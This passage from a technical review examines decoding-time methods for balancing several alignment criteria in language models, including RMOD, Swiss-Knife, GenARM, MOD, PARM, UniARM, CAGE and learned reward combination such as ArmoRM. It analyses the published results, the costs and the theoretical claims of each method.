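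Keeping the highest-scoring block departs from the theory when the theoretical solution is to choose at random. With blocks valued (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), a large λ and equal weights, the best response is mostly to pick randomly between the first two. The practical algorithm takes one of them, which has a value of 0 on one criterion. Later blocks can partly make up for this, because the value functions predict the reward of the whole response and RMOD recalculates the weights for each block. In one response that Son and colleagues analysed, most of the weight was on truthfulness for the first two blocks and later moved towards safety.

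### What λ does to the weights

Son and colleagues state that a small λ spreads the weights evenly, so RMOD behaves like an equal-weight search, and that a large λ concentrates them on the worst criterion. Their experiments with λ from 0.1 to 10 showed this pattern. The exact problem tends to do the opposite.

When λ is close to zero, log Z is nearly λ times the average weighted value of the blocks. That average is lowest when all the weight is on the criterion with the lowest average value, so a small λ gives the most concentrated weights. When λ is large, log Z depends mostly on the few blocks with the highest weighted values, and keeping all of those values low may require weight on several criteria.

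If we replace block 3 in the example with one valued (0.3, 0.6), the exact weight on helpfulness is zero for every λ up to about 2.1. It then rises to 0.23 at λ = 5 and 0.32 at λ = 10, and approaches 0.4 as λ grows.

The experiments show the pattern the update would produce if it stopped early. With the original three blocks and η = 1, a single update reduces the weight on helpfulness from 0.5 to 0.494 at λ = 0.1, to 0.413 at λ = 1 and almost to zero at λ = 5. Block 2 overtakes block 1 once this weight falls below 0.43, which takes one update at λ = 1 and about 16 at λ = 0.1. The update also slows down as a weight shrinks, because w_g appears inside the exponential. At λ = 0.1, even a very long run would leave a weight of about 0.28 on helpfulness, whereas the exact solution leaves none.

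In the practical algorithm, λ works mainly as a step size. A developer can use it to move between equal weights and the worst-case rule. The right setting depends on η and the number of updates, but Son and colleagues report neither. λ doesn't directly control the distance from the reference model, because the algorithm always keeps the highest-scoring block.

### How well RMOD balances the criteria

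Son and colleagues used gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, as the reference model in all their experiments. They tested RMOD on three datasets:

- Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, with those two criteria
- UltraFeedback, a set of general requests, with five criteria including safety, honesty and instruction-following
- ValuePrism, a set of everyday situations with moral aspects, with up to ten criteria such as autonomy, justice and compassion

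The training data contained four responses from the reference model to each prompt, or 16 for UltraFeedback. The value functions started from a reward model based on GPT-2, with one output per criterion, and were trained with the first and noisier of Mudgal and colleagues' losses. One pass through the data took about eight hours on one A100 graphics processor.

RMOD consistently improved the worst criterion, as measured by the reward models. On the helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, with 16-token blocks and K = 16, its average worst-case reward was 1.27, compared with 1.12 for the same search with equal weights. It also scored higher at K = 2, 4 and 8. On ValuePrism, both methods got worse as the number of criteria grew, but RMOD stayed ahead of equal weights. When the experimenters added the ten values in reverse order, the results with only two criteria were worse than in the original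 order, so part of the decline comes from particular values that are hard to satisfy.

On UltraFeedback, the equal-weight search gave up some safety to improve the other criteria, and RMOD did not. Son and colleagues then removed safety, which conflicted most with the other criteria. RMOD still had a higher average reward than the equal-weight search on all four remaining criteria.

RMOD's advantage was much smaller when an independent judge scored the responses. Son and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o score responses to 1,024 test prompts separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. A method won a prompt if the lower of its two scores was higher than the lower of the reference model's two scores. RMOD won 59.1% of the time and the equal-weight search won 57.6%. The gap is 1.5 percentage points, and its standard error would be about 2.2 points if the two results were independent. Both methods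 answered the same prompts, so a prompt-by-prompt comparison might be more precise, but these totals do not show that RMOD is better than equal weights.

GPT-4o also judged best-of-16, in which the original reward models chose among complete responses. Selecting with equal weights won on 57.0% of prompts, and selecting for helpfulness alone won on 58.5%, close to RMOD's result. Selecting with the worst-case rule won on only 52.6%, down from 54.2% at K = 8, a fall that Son and colleagues attribute to over-optimisation of the harmlessness reward model. RMOD's lead over worst-case best-of-16 is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. The benefit of the worst-case rule in this test evidently depended on how the search used it.

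### Fewer samples, but slower ones

At K = 16, on one A100, RMOD took 3.28 seconds to produce 100 tokens. Controlled decoding with fixed weights took 3.14 seconds, so calculating the weights adds less than 5% to the time. Best-of-K took 1.0 second, and generating one ordinary response took 0.32 seconds. Best-of-K and block search both generate 16 tokens for every one they return, but block search has to stop every 16 tokens to score the candidates and continue from the best one.

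At equal K, block search is about three times slower than best-of-K, so it can save time only if it reaches the same reward with a smaller K. Son and colleagues measured how the average worst-case reward on the helpfulness and harmlessness prompts changes with K. A 256-token block is as long as the longest response allowed, so the right half of the table is effectively best-of-K with the value functions scoring the responses.

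| K | Reward, 16-token blocks | KL ceiling | Reward, 256-token blocks | KL ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.68 | 2.9 | 0.46 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 9.4 | 0.62 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 1.13 | 18.1 | 0.74 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 1.27 | 27.7 | 0.80 | 3.0 |

Sampling four short blocks at a time gives a higher reward (0.95) than sampling 16 complete responses (0.80). A separate comparison, in which the original reward models chose among the complete responses, gave the same result. On this measure, searching in blocks therefore requires at most a quarter as much generated text. How much time it saves is unknown, because the published latencies cover only 16 candidates (K = 16). Cutting K to 4 may not cut the time to a quarter, because a graphics processor handles the candidates in parallel and the search still has to stop just as often. There are also no GPT-4o judgments of RMOD at small K.

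The higher reward also comes with a larger possible divergence from the reference model. Sampling two short blocks at a time has almost the same KL ceiling as sampling 16 complete responses (2.9 against 3.0) but gives less reward (0.68 against 0.80). This agrees with Mudgal and colleagues, who found that larger blocks, up to the 32 tokens they tested, gave a better win rate for a given divergence. They compared methods only at divergences below 10, because models beyond that point show clear signs of over-optimisation. RMOD's main results have a ceiling of 27.7. The true divergence may be much lower, but nobody has measured it.

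On UltraFeedback, very short blocks of 4 or 8 tokens also improved the worst-case reward less than blocks of 16 or 32, which gave the largest improvement. Son and colleagues suggest that a value function distinguishes poorly between such short continuations.

Block search can show text sooner than best-of-n, although it takes longer to finish. At the measured rates, RMOD can show its first 16 tokens after about half a second, while best-of-16 shows nothing until it has finished a 256-token response after about 2.6 seconds. RMOD takes over eight seconds to complete a response of that length. Son and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on RMOD's outputs, and that model can respond without the search.

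### Swiss-Knife: comparing candidates in pairs

Swiss-Knife, which Karmakar and colleagues introduced in September 2026, is meant to reduce over-optimisation by comparing the candidates in pairs and then choosing partly at random. It works on steps of a response instead of blocks of fixed length:

1. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, proposes seven candidate steps.
2. Three scorers, for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, each give every candidate a score and an uncertainty.
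3. The system normalises the scores within the batch and combines them using the weight vector.
4. The candidates play a five-round tournament, which gives each a rating like a chess player's.
5. The system draws one candidate at random, with higher probabilities for those with better ratings and scores.

Each scorer is a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that changes a larger model's behaviour without retraining all of it. A candidate scores well if its text is more probable with the adapter than without it. Because the larger model stays the same, replacing a scorer takes 0.05 milliseconds.

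The probability of winning a match depends on the difference in scores divided by the combined uncertainty, √(σ₁² + σ₂²). If one candidate leads by 1 point and both uncertainties are 0.5, it wins with probability 0.92. If both uncertainties are 2, the probability falls to 0.64. Half of the score difference comes from the scorers, and the other half comes from the probability the small model assigns to the text.

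Karmakar and colleagues prove that a broad class of rules has this form. They list six conditions. For example, adding a constant to every score must not change the ranking, and a more uncertain score must have less influence. Any rule that meets all six gives candidate i the rating

R_i = Σ g((μ_i − μ_j) / s(σ_i, σ_j))

where the sum runs over the other candidates j, μ is a score, g is an increasing function and s combines two uncertainties. They acknowledge that the proof needs one further assumption, about how the uncertainties enter the comparison.

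If all the uncertainties are equal, this formula ranks the candidates in the same order as their scores, so comparing in pairs changes the ranking only when some scores are more uncertain than others. In an experiment with 125 harmlessness prompts, randomly reassigning the uncertainties among the candidates made no detectable difference to the results. Setting all the uncertainties to zero gave slightly worse results than reassigning them. The system's measure of uncertainty apparently does not identify which scores are unreliable.

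### What the stability theorem covers

The second theorem of Karmakar and colleagues concerns errors in the scores. If a system always picks the maximum, an error slightly larger than half the gap between the top two candidates can reverse the choice completely. With scores of 0.50 and 0.45, an error of 0.03 in each is enough. If the system draws a candidate at random using the pairwise ratings, its selection probabilities change by at most

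2 × (N − 1) × L × error / (T × s)

Here N is the number of candidates, L is the steepest slope of g, s is the smallest combined uncertainty, and T is a temperature, with higher values making the draw more random. With seven candidates, uncertainties of 1 and the system's temperature of 8, an error of 0.1 can shift at most about 4% of the probability between candidates.

However, the theorem compares picking the highest score with drawing at random from the ratings, so it changes both the selection method and the quantity used. A lemma in the same proof implies that drawing at random from the scores, at the same temperature, limits the shift to 0.1/8, or about 1%. The stability therefore comes from the random draw, and a system that always picked the highest pairwise rating could still switch completely after a tiny error.

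Because the choice is partly random, the system often doesn't select its highest-rated candidate. Suppose the seven candidates have evenly spaced scores and their tournament ratings follow the same pattern. Ignoring a small penalty for uncertainty, the published settings select the best candidate about 23% of the time and the worst about 8%, compared with 14% for each if the choice were purely random.

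### Swiss-Knife's results

Karmakar and colleagues tested the system on 120 prompts with seven weight vectors, using a larger Qwen model as the judge. Their main measure is the harmonic mean of quality, safety and honesty, which is low if any of the three is low. Swiss-Knife scored 0.797, followed by the larger model that carries the adapters, run without steering, at 0.750. Best-of-7 scored 0.742, and the other three steering methods scored lower still. Compared with the unsteered model, Swiss-Knife gained mainly in quality (0.800 against 0.696) and was slightly less safe (0.964 against 0.975).

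The difference is too large to be chance, but its cause is uncertain. All of Swiss-Knife's text comes from the 3-billion-parameter model that proposes the steps, while the 0.750 comes from a different, 7-billion-parameter model. The experiment did not test the small model without steering, so some or all of the gain may come from how that model writes. Karmakar and colleagues also tuned Swiss-Knife's settings but ran the competing methods with their published defaults.

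The scores also correlate only weakly with the requested weights, as would be expected from a draw this close to random. Across the seven weight vectors, Swiss-Knife's combined score varied by 0.028, while that of the unsteered model, which ignores the weights, varied by 0.030. Putting all the weight on honesty gave an honesty score of 0.649, lower than the 0.685 from equal weights.

Swiss-Knife generated 2.13 tokens per second with three scorers and 4.83 with one, compared with 24.5 for the unsteered model. Each additional criterion therefore slows the search noticeably.

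## Steering each token with reward models

Token-level steering generates a single response, whereas block search generates several continuations and keeps one. At each step, the reference model and one or more reward models each assign a probability to every possible next token, and the system multiplies each token's probabilities together before choosing one. The extra computation comes from running the reward models.

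### Turning a reward into a factor for each token

The method starts from the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, in which the best aligned model gives a response y a probability proportional to p(y) × exp(r(y)/β). An ordinary reward model supplies r only for a complete response. Some earlier systems applied such a model to unfinished text, which it had never seen in training. Others completed a response for every candidate token, which is slow. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, instead make the reward a sum over tokens:

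r(y) = Σ log π(token t | prompt and earlier tokens)

Here π is a second language model, which serves as the token-level reward model. The exponential turns this sum into a product, and p(y) is already a product of next-token probabilities. Pairing the factors for each token gives the rule

q(next token) ∝ p(next token) × π(next token)^(1/β)

The sign ∝ means that the system divides the results by their total so that they sum to one. With several criteria and a weight vector w, each criterion has its own factor:

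q(next token) ∝ p(next token) × π₁(next token)^(w₁/β) × π₂(next token)^(w₂/β) × …

In principle, any reward function r can be replaced by an equivalent one whose values are log-probabilities. Xu and colleagues subtract, for each prompt, the logarithm of the sum of exp(r) over all responses, which gives the logarithm of a probability distribution. The subtracted amount is the same for every response to the prompt, so it doesn't change the predicted preferences or the best aligned model.

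However, that proof concerns complete responses, and choosing tokens one at a time adds an approximation. Suppose that β = 1 and a response has two tokens, the first of which is A or B with probability 0.5 under both the reference model and the reward model. After A, both models give the same second token a probability of 0.9. After B, the reference model gives the two possible second tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the reward model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The token-by-token rule starts with A half the time, but the exact solution does so 82% of the time because it accounts for the models' disagreement after B. A value function is trained to predict such consequences directly, while a token-level reward model captures them only to the extent that it has learned to from training on whole responses.

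Training this reward model uses the same comparisons and Bradley–Terry loss as training an ordinary one, but replaces the score with the sum of the log-probabilities of the response's tokens, multiplied by a constant. Because the reward model has the architecture of a language model, it scores every token in the vocabulary in one pass.

### One token, two weight vectors

Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe together, and the models consider three possible first words. With β = 1, the rule gives these probabilities:

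| First word | Reference | Helpfulness model | Harmlessness model | Result, weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Result, weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.624 | 0.267 |
| Usually | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.297 | 0.506 |
| Sorry | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.079 | 0.227 |

For "Yes" under the first weight vector, the product is 0.5 × 0.6^0.8 × 0.1^0.2 = 0.210. The products for the other words are 0.100 and 0.026, and dividing 0.210 by the total of 0.336 gives 0.624. Moving weight to harmlessness makes "Usually" the most likely word without retraining any model.

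Taking logarithms turns the rule into a weighted sum with the exponents as weights, so the effect of a weight again depends on the scale of each reward model. In a test with two criteria, Xu and colleagues varied the helpfulness exponent between 0 and 1 but the harmlessness exponent between 0 and 5.

### Combining separately tuned models

The earliest of these designs is multi-objective decoding (MOD), from *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024). It fine-tunes one copy of the language model for each criterion, then multiplies the copies' next-token probabilities, each raised to the power of its criterion's weight. It needs no reward models during generation.

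The formula follows from the same exact solution. A copy tuned for criterion i gives each response a probability proportional to p × exp(r_i/β). If the weights sum to one, the weighted product of these copies is proportional to p × exp(Σ w_i r_i/β), which is the solution for the weighted reward. The reference model appears once in the product, so the system never has to run it separately. The derivation requires all the copies to have the same reference model and β. MOD picks the most probable token at each step, which is another approximation.

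On a dialogue task with helpfulness, harmlessness and humour weighted equally, MOD achieved an overall reward 12.8% higher than merging the copies' parameters into one model did. Retraining the model balanced harmlessness with humour better than MOD did, but each weight vector needs its own training run. MOD's weights can also be negative, as long as they sum to one, so a user can steer away from a quality.

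This method needs a full-sized model for each criterion. With three criteria, the developer has to tune the language model three times and run all three versions for every token. Shi and colleagues save memory by storing the versions as LoRA adapters on a shared model, but each version still has to process the text.

### One reward model per criterion

GenARM, by Xu and colleagues, leaves the language model unchanged and trains one token-level reward model for each criterion. The reward models can be much smaller than the model they steer. On AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 general instructions, steering a 70-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter reward model gave more than 70% of the improvement that fine-tuning the larger model would have given.

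With a single reward model for general preferences, GenARM was also about as good as fine-tuning at the 7-billion-parameter scale. GPT-4 rated its responses better than the fine-tuned model's on 48% of 300 prompts and worse on 45%, a difference well within sampling error. GenARM won on 65% of prompts and lost on 26% against a method that applies a response-level reward model to unfinished text. It took 7.3 seconds to generate 128 tokens, while a method that looks ahead from ten candidates at each token took 131 seconds.

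GenARM beat best-of-16 at all three model sizes. Xu and colleagues put best-of-16's generation time at 16 times the reference model's, but this is total computation time, and the wait is much shorter when the candidates run in parallel.

Xu and colleagues tested GenARM on two criteria using PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, which labels helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and had GPT-4 judge answers to 500 prompts. GenARM's trade-offs were better than those from merging the parameters of tuned models, and similar to those from retraining for each weight vector. When a user asked how to post a tweet that looks as if it came from the president, GenARM with equal coefficients advised against impersonation and suggested a parody account. A model tuned only for helpfulness explained how to do it, and one tuned only for harmlessness just refused.

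In *LLMdoctor*, Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026) object that GenARM's training provides only one label for a whole response. The reward model has to spread that label over all the tokens, so neutral words such as "and" can get high rewards just because they appear in preferred responses. LLMdoctor measures each token's importance. It prompts the large model once to be helpful and once to be unhelpful, and compares the probabilities the two versions give to each token of an existing response. Tokens with a small difference get no reward. The others get a positive reward if people preferred the response and a negative one if they did not. A smaller model learns from these token rewards and then steers the large model by the same multiplication as in GenARM.

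In a test of alignment to general preferences, GPT-4o rated LLMdoctor better than GenARM on 58.5% of 300 prompts and worse on 34.3%. For helpfulness and harmlessness, Shen and colleagues train one steering model per criterion, so the compute needed still grows with the number of criteria. They also argue that a large model steered by GenARM imitates the small reward model, which limits its quality. The formula implies this only when steering is strong, meaning β is small enough for the reward model's factor to overwhelm p. At moderate settings, the large model still contributes.

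### One reward model for every weight vector

GenARM trains its reward models separately, so they are not trained to work in combination. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains a single token-level reward model that takes the weight vector as an input. The model has to behave differently for each weight vector without storing separate parameters for each.

An ordinary LoRA adapter adds a product BA to a large weight matrix, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. PARM inserts a small square matrix between them:

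new weights = original weights + s × B W(w) A

The scale s is fixed, and W is only 8 × 8 in the main experiment. One 4 × 4 block of W is the same for every weight vector and holds what the criteria have in common. A linear layer computes another 4 × 4 block from the weight vector, and the rest of W is zero. Lin and colleagues prove that this form is more expressive than a plain adapter. The gain comes from using the same B and A for all weight vectors. For any single weight vector, the form is no more expressive than a plain adapter, because B and W could be multiplied into a new B.

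Training repeats five steps:

1. Draw a random weight vector.
2. Compute W, and from it the reward model's parameters.
3. Take a batch of comparisons for each criterion and calculate the ordinary reward-model loss on each batch.
4. Add the losses, each multiplied by the weight of its criterion.
5. Adjust the adapter to reduce the total, leaving the original model unchanged.

Lin and colleagues tested PARM on PKU-SafeRLHF-10K with 11 weight vectors, from all harmlessness to all helpfulness. Two public reward models scored the responses. The main measure was hypervolume, the size of the region of scores that a method's set of trade-offs dominates. PARM reached 113.38, GenARM 99.34, MOD 89.96 and parameter merging 69.79. A second measure multiplies the scores by the requested weights and averages the totals, so it rises when responses do well on the criteria the user cares about. On this measure,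 PARM scored 2.59, MOD 2.15 and GenARM 0.80.

The comparison is flawed because PARM trained for two passes through the data and GenARM's models for one. Among PARM's own variants, a single reward model with a simpler adapter reached a hypervolume of 101.81, barely above GenARM. Making all of W depend on the weight vector gave 104.42, and reserving half of W for shared features gave PARM's full 113.38. Joint training therefore seems to help little without a suitable adapter.

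The same 7-billion-parameter PARM also steered a 65-billion-parameter model, with a hypervolume of 121.73 against GenARM's 114.76. PARM's lead was far larger, 82.12 to 44.38, when a 1.1-billion-parameter reward model steered a 7-billion-parameter model for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. In this test, both methods trained for one pass.

Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *UniARM*, argue that PARM's two blocks do not separate shared features from those of each criterion cleanly. In UniARM, a shared adapter produces one set of internal features h, and the weight vector only scales and shifts them:

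new features = (1 + γ) × h + η

UniARM computes γ and η from a weighted average of the embeddings (numerical representations) of short descriptions of the criteria. It also adds a second loss that trains the reward model to prefer whichever response in each pair has the higher weighted total score.

On the safety data, UniARM reached a hypervolume of 129.16, compared with 108.95 for PARM in the same experiment. Without the second loss it still reached 123.53, so the new adapter accounts for most of the gain. The lead was smaller when steering a 13-billion-parameter model on three criteria, where UniARM reached 125.62 and PARM 119.16. Public reward models labelled the training pairs and also scored the results, so these figures do not show whether people would notice the improvement.

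### Why one model is not k times faster

Lin and colleagues state that PARM generates text k times faster than GenARM when there are k criteria, because it replaces k reward models with one. In their test with three criteria, PARM took 38.96 seconds to generate 512 tokens and GenARM took 48.39, so PARM was only 1.24 times as fast.

The claim leaves out the model being steered, which both systems run once per token. If the total time is a fixed part plus an equal amount for each reward model, these figures imply 4.7 seconds per reward model and 34.2 seconds for everything else. Even a reward model that took no time would make generation only 1.41 times as fast. The number of parameters the developer trains did fall threefold, from 4.59 million to 1.53 million.

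The gain is larger when the reward models are large relative to the model they steer. A rough estimate assumes that time is proportional to the total number of parameters in use:

| Models, with three criteria | GenARM | PARM | Measured speed-up | Estimate from size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1-billion reward models steering 7 billion, 512 tokens | 48.39 s | 38.96 s | 1.24 | 1.27 |
| 7-billion reward models steering 13 billion, 128 tokens | 18.61 s | 8.69 s | 2.14 | 1.70 |

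The second row comes from Xie and colleagues, whose UniARM took exactly as long as PARM. The measured gain in that row exceeds the estimate, so model size is not the only factor. If every model were the same size, the estimated gain would be (k + 1)/2, or twofold for three criteria. Steering with small reward models adds little computation, so merging several into one saves little.

### Treating the criteria as players in a game

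All the designs so far add up the weighted rewards. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes CAGE, a system in which each criterion is a player that chooses how strongly to favor each token. The idea comes from economic models in which one agent responds to incentives from several parties.

At each step, CAGE takes the 50 most likely next tokens. Player j has a score q_j for each token, based on GenARM's reward model for that criterion, and may offer a push y_j between zero and its weighted score w_j q_j. The language model's response to the total push Y is the familiar one:

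q(next token) ∝ p(next token) × exp(Y/τ)

The number τ plays the role of β. A player's payoff is the average of w_j q_j − y_j over the tokens that the model might choose. Pushing makes a favoured token more likely, but the push is subtracted from the player's payoff whenever the model chooses that token. In an equilibrium, no player can increase its payoff by changing only its own push. CAGE searches for an equilibrium by repeatedly calculating each player's best push while holding the others fixed.

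For example, let τ = 1 and suppose two tokens each start with a probability of 50%. A single player values the first token at 3 and the second at 0. A full push of 3 would raise the first token's probability to 95%, but pushing that hard would cancel the player's whole benefit. Its best push is 0.44, which raises the probability to 61%. If a second player values the second token at 3 and the first at 0, each player pushes its preferred token by 1. The probabilities stay at 50%, and both players end up worse off than if neither had pushed.

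The payoffs imply that, in equilibrium, each player subtracts a fixed cut-off from its weighted score for every token and pushes the token by what remains, or not at all if nothing remains. Among tokens that every player pushes, the result is the ordinary weighted sum. Unlike that sum, CAGE ignores differences between scores that fall below a player's cut-off. The harmlessness player therefore treats two tokens below its cut-off alike, even if one is mildly risky and the other dangerous.

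Chen and colleagues prove that the equilibrium probabilities are unique. The algorithm is not guaranteed to converge in general, but if it does, the result satisfies the first-order conditions for an equilibrium. Their third theorem is that the equilibrium maximises the weighted total of the scores minus two penalties for departing from the reference model. The exact form of those penalties is doubtful, because the proof treats as constant a term that depends on the token probabilities.

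Another theorem bounds how much small errors in the scores can change the result, but its condition is too strict to be useful. With 50 tokens and two criteria, τ must be about two million times the size of the scores the players hold back. Any player that pushes holds back at least τ, so the condition fails whenever CAGE steers.

On 1,000 safety prompts, CAGE's hypervolume was 261.26, more than twice that of MOD (114.05), GenARM (110.66) or PARM (102.64). With helpfulness, harmlessness and humour as the criteria, CAGE's hypervolume was only slightly higher than GenARM's, at 7.26 against 7.17. CAGE did much better than GenARM at trading helpfulness against humour, but worse at trading harmlessness against humour.

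CAGE's advantage on safety may come partly from stronger steering. CAGE ran with τ = 0.1, which multiplies the weighted scores by 10, while GenARM's exponents added up to 1. When Chen and colleagues raised τ from 0.2 to 0.4, CAGE's hypervolume fell from 271 to 219. They did not test GenARM with larger exponents, so the benefit of the game itself is uncertain. PARM also ranked below GenARM in their experiment, whereas Lin and colleagues and Xie and colleagues found the reverse. The ranking evidently depends on training and generation settings.

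Solving the game at every token is slow. CAGE took 67.0 seconds per prompt on one A100 graphics processor, compared with 22.3 for GenARM and 14.3 for PARM. CAGE uses GenARM's reward models, so the solver takes up about two-thirds of its time. Searching directly for each player's cut-off would leave one unknown per criterion instead of 50, which might save much of this time. The reward models also take about 1.6 hours each to train, although Chen and colleagues call CAGE training-free.

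### Steering through internal activations

A developer can also change the language model's internal activations, the numbers it passes from one layer to the next. Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2025) do this in *Towards Low-Resource Alignment to Diverse Perspectives with Sparse Feedback* to represent people's perspectives instead of criteria. They run the model on 50 examples, with and without written feedback from one perspective in the prompt, and average the difference in activations. Adding this average later steers the model towards that perspective without any feedback in the prompt. They calculate the difference with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a large set of features, few of them active at once.

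The results were mixed. On a survey of global opinions, steering brought the model's distribution of answers closer to people's, reducing the distance from 0.345 to 0.291 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.414 to 0.289 for Gemma 2 9B. On detecting hate speech under legal definitions, a combined measure of precision and recall rose from 15.3 to 30.4 for Llama but fell from 36.8 to 21.4 for Gemma. The best layer to change varied with the model, task and perspective, and steering produced more nonsensical text.

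Luo and colleagues also tried "pluralistic decoding", which combines next-token probabilities. It runs the model once with each perspective's feedback, amplifies the difference the feedback makes, and adds up the resulting log-probabilities. With feedback on every question, this reduced the distance on the opinion survey to about 0.24 for both models, lower than with activation steering. Using the two techniques together did not consistently improve the results.

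### Access, vocabularies and weights

Token-level steering needs the reference model's next-token probabilities at every step, so unlike best-of-K, it does not work with a service that returns only finished text. Activation steering requires even more access, because the developer has to read and change the model's internal state. It also requires a suitable autoencoder that has already been trained.

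The models must also share a tokeniser, the component that splits text into tokens. Otherwise, the reward model's probability for a token has no counterpart in the reference model to be multiplied with. Shi and colleagues list this as MOD's one requirement. The weak-to-strong experiments accordingly pair related models, such as Alpaca-7B with Alpaca-65B. A reward model can thus steer a larger related model without retraining, but a model with a different vocabulary needs a new reward model. An ordinary reward model avoids this problem because it can read the finished text with its own tokeniser.

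MOD, GenARM, PARM, UniARM and LLMdoctor need someone to supply the weights, as does CAGE, which uses them to limit each player's influence. Pluralistic decoding calculates its own weights, giving a perspective more weight when the model is less certain of the next token, but that uncertainty doesn't measure how much the perspective should count. RMOD doesn't need supplied weights because it uses worst-case weights to protect the lowest-scoring criterion, but a user's priorities still have to come from that user's judgements.

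## Learning how to weigh criteria from preference data

Learned combination estimates the weight of each criterion from people's overall judgements, so nobody has to set the weights by hand. The developer scores responses with several reward models or judges (language models prompted to give scores), collects overall ratings or comparisons of the same responses, and fits a function that combines the scores into one number.

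### From a weighted sum to a small network

The simplest such function is a linear regression:

predicted rating = b₀ + b₁ × helpfulness + b₂ × harmlessness + b₃ × brevity

Fitting chooses the coefficients that minimise the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. If the harmlessness scores were ten times larger, b₂ would be a tenth of the size and the predictions would stay the same. The arbitrary scale of each score therefore doesn't matter here, although it can change the result of a fixed rule. Overlapping criteria are more of a problem, because when two scores nearly always rise and fall together, many different pairs of coefficients fit the data about equally well.

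In a linear regression, raising harmlessness from 1 to 2 is worth as much as raising it from 8 to 9. A generalised additive model removes this restriction by passing each score through its own curve before adding the results. It can learn that harmlessness matters a lot at the bottom of the scale and hardly at all near the top. A small neural network can also learn interactions, for example that brevity is valuable only when the answer is correct, but its rule is harder to inspect.

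### Ten judges and 14 simulated raters

*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) compared these options. It used ten judges, each with a detailed rubric for one quality, such as truthfulness, clarity or harmlessness. A language model simulated 14 personas, including a child, a professor and a chief executive. For each of 2,000 responses from UltraFeedback, the target was the rating of one persona chosen at random. The results below are for the 20% of responses held out for testing. R² is the share of the variation in ratings that a method explains.

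| Method | R² |
|---|---|
| Best single judge, rescaled | 0.353 |
| Mean of the ten judges, rescaled | 0.498 |
| Linear regression on one number | 0.544 |
| Additive model on all ten scores | 0.575 |
| Small network on all ten scores | 0.578 |

The regression's only input was the mean score or the best judge's score, so it did not weigh the judges against each other. Yet it achieved more than half of the network's gain over the rescaled mean. Learned weights, curves and interactions together added only a further 0.034. The study did not include a regression with a separate coefficient for each judge, so it does not show whether the curves were necessary. The additive model and the network scored almost the same, which suggests that interactions contributed little.

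The choice of target mattered more than the choice of function. When Sprejer and colleagues replaced the random persona's rating with the average of all 14, the additive model's R² rose to 0.695. Models trained for one persona at a time had R² values from 0.442 for the child to 0.693 for the student. A shared function has no input identifying the rater, so it can at best predict an average.

Truthfulness and instruction-following were consistently among the most important judges in the additive model, while harmlessness, honesty and explanatory depth contributed least. Sprejer and colleagues call this result concerning for safety-critical uses. They measured importance as one minus a p-value, which reflects the strength of the evidence for an effect, not the size of the effect. Harmlessness may also have scored low because few responses to ordinary requests are dangerous. A criterion that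 hardly varies in the training data does little to predict ratings there, even if it would be decisive for a dangerous request.

When Sprejer and colleagues distorted the judges' scales, for example by making the judges too generous, R² fell by up to 40% for the simple mean but stayed fairly stable for the learned functions. They attribute this stability to corrections learned during training, which can only work for distortions present in the training data. Faulty ratings from the personas harmed the learned functions more. R² stayed above 0.50 with random noise in 30% of the personas, but fell below 0.40 when half the personas rated consistently too high or too low, or avoided the ends of the scale.

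### Weights that depend on the prompt

A gating network sets the weights separately for each prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known early example, ArmoRM, in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They froze an existing reward model based on Llama-3 8B and fitted a linear layer that predicts 19 ratings, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, from the model's internal representation of a response. They then froze that layer too, and trained a small gating network that maps the prompt's representation to non-negative weights that sum to one. The final score is the weighted sum of the ratings.

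Suppose one user asks how to boil an egg and another asks whether ibuprofen is safe with blood pressure tablets. Each prompt has a short answer and a detailed one with precautions. To isolate the effect of the gate, assume that the short answer's scores are the same for both prompts, and so are the detailed answer's. The weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and brevity are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 for the egg question, and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for the ibuprofen question.

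| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Brevity | Total, egg | Total, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 7 | 6 | 9 | 7.7 | 6.8 |
| Detailed | 7 | 9 | 3 | 5.6 | 7.4 |

For the medicine prompt, the gate moves 0.3 of the weight from brevity to harmlessness, so the detailed answer gets the highest score. With any fixed set of weights, the same answer would have scored highest for both prompts.

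The gate learns these weights from comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry loss. Suppose that it initially gives harmlessness and brevity 0.25 each for the medicine prompt. The short answer then leads by 0.75, and the model gives an annotator's choice of the detailed answer a probability of only 32%. Training therefore moves weight towards harmlessness, on which the chosen answer did better. With the weights in the example, the probability is 65%. (ArmoRM also learns a factor that multiplies the score difference, here set to 1.)

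Most of the 19 ratings rose with response length, and non-negative weights cannot cancel this out. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from every other rating, choosing each multiple so that the adjusted rating was uncorrelated with verbosity on UltraFeedback.

On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models prefer the better of two responses, ArmoRM scored 89.0. An ordinary reward model built on the same base model scored 83.6, and a reward model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. ArmoRM's largest gains over the ordinary model were in difficult conversations (76.8 against 65.1) and reasoning (97.3 against 86.4), while accuracy in easy conversations fell slightly. Wang and colleagues did not test the same ratings with fixed weights, so the gain could also come from the extra rating data or the correction for length.

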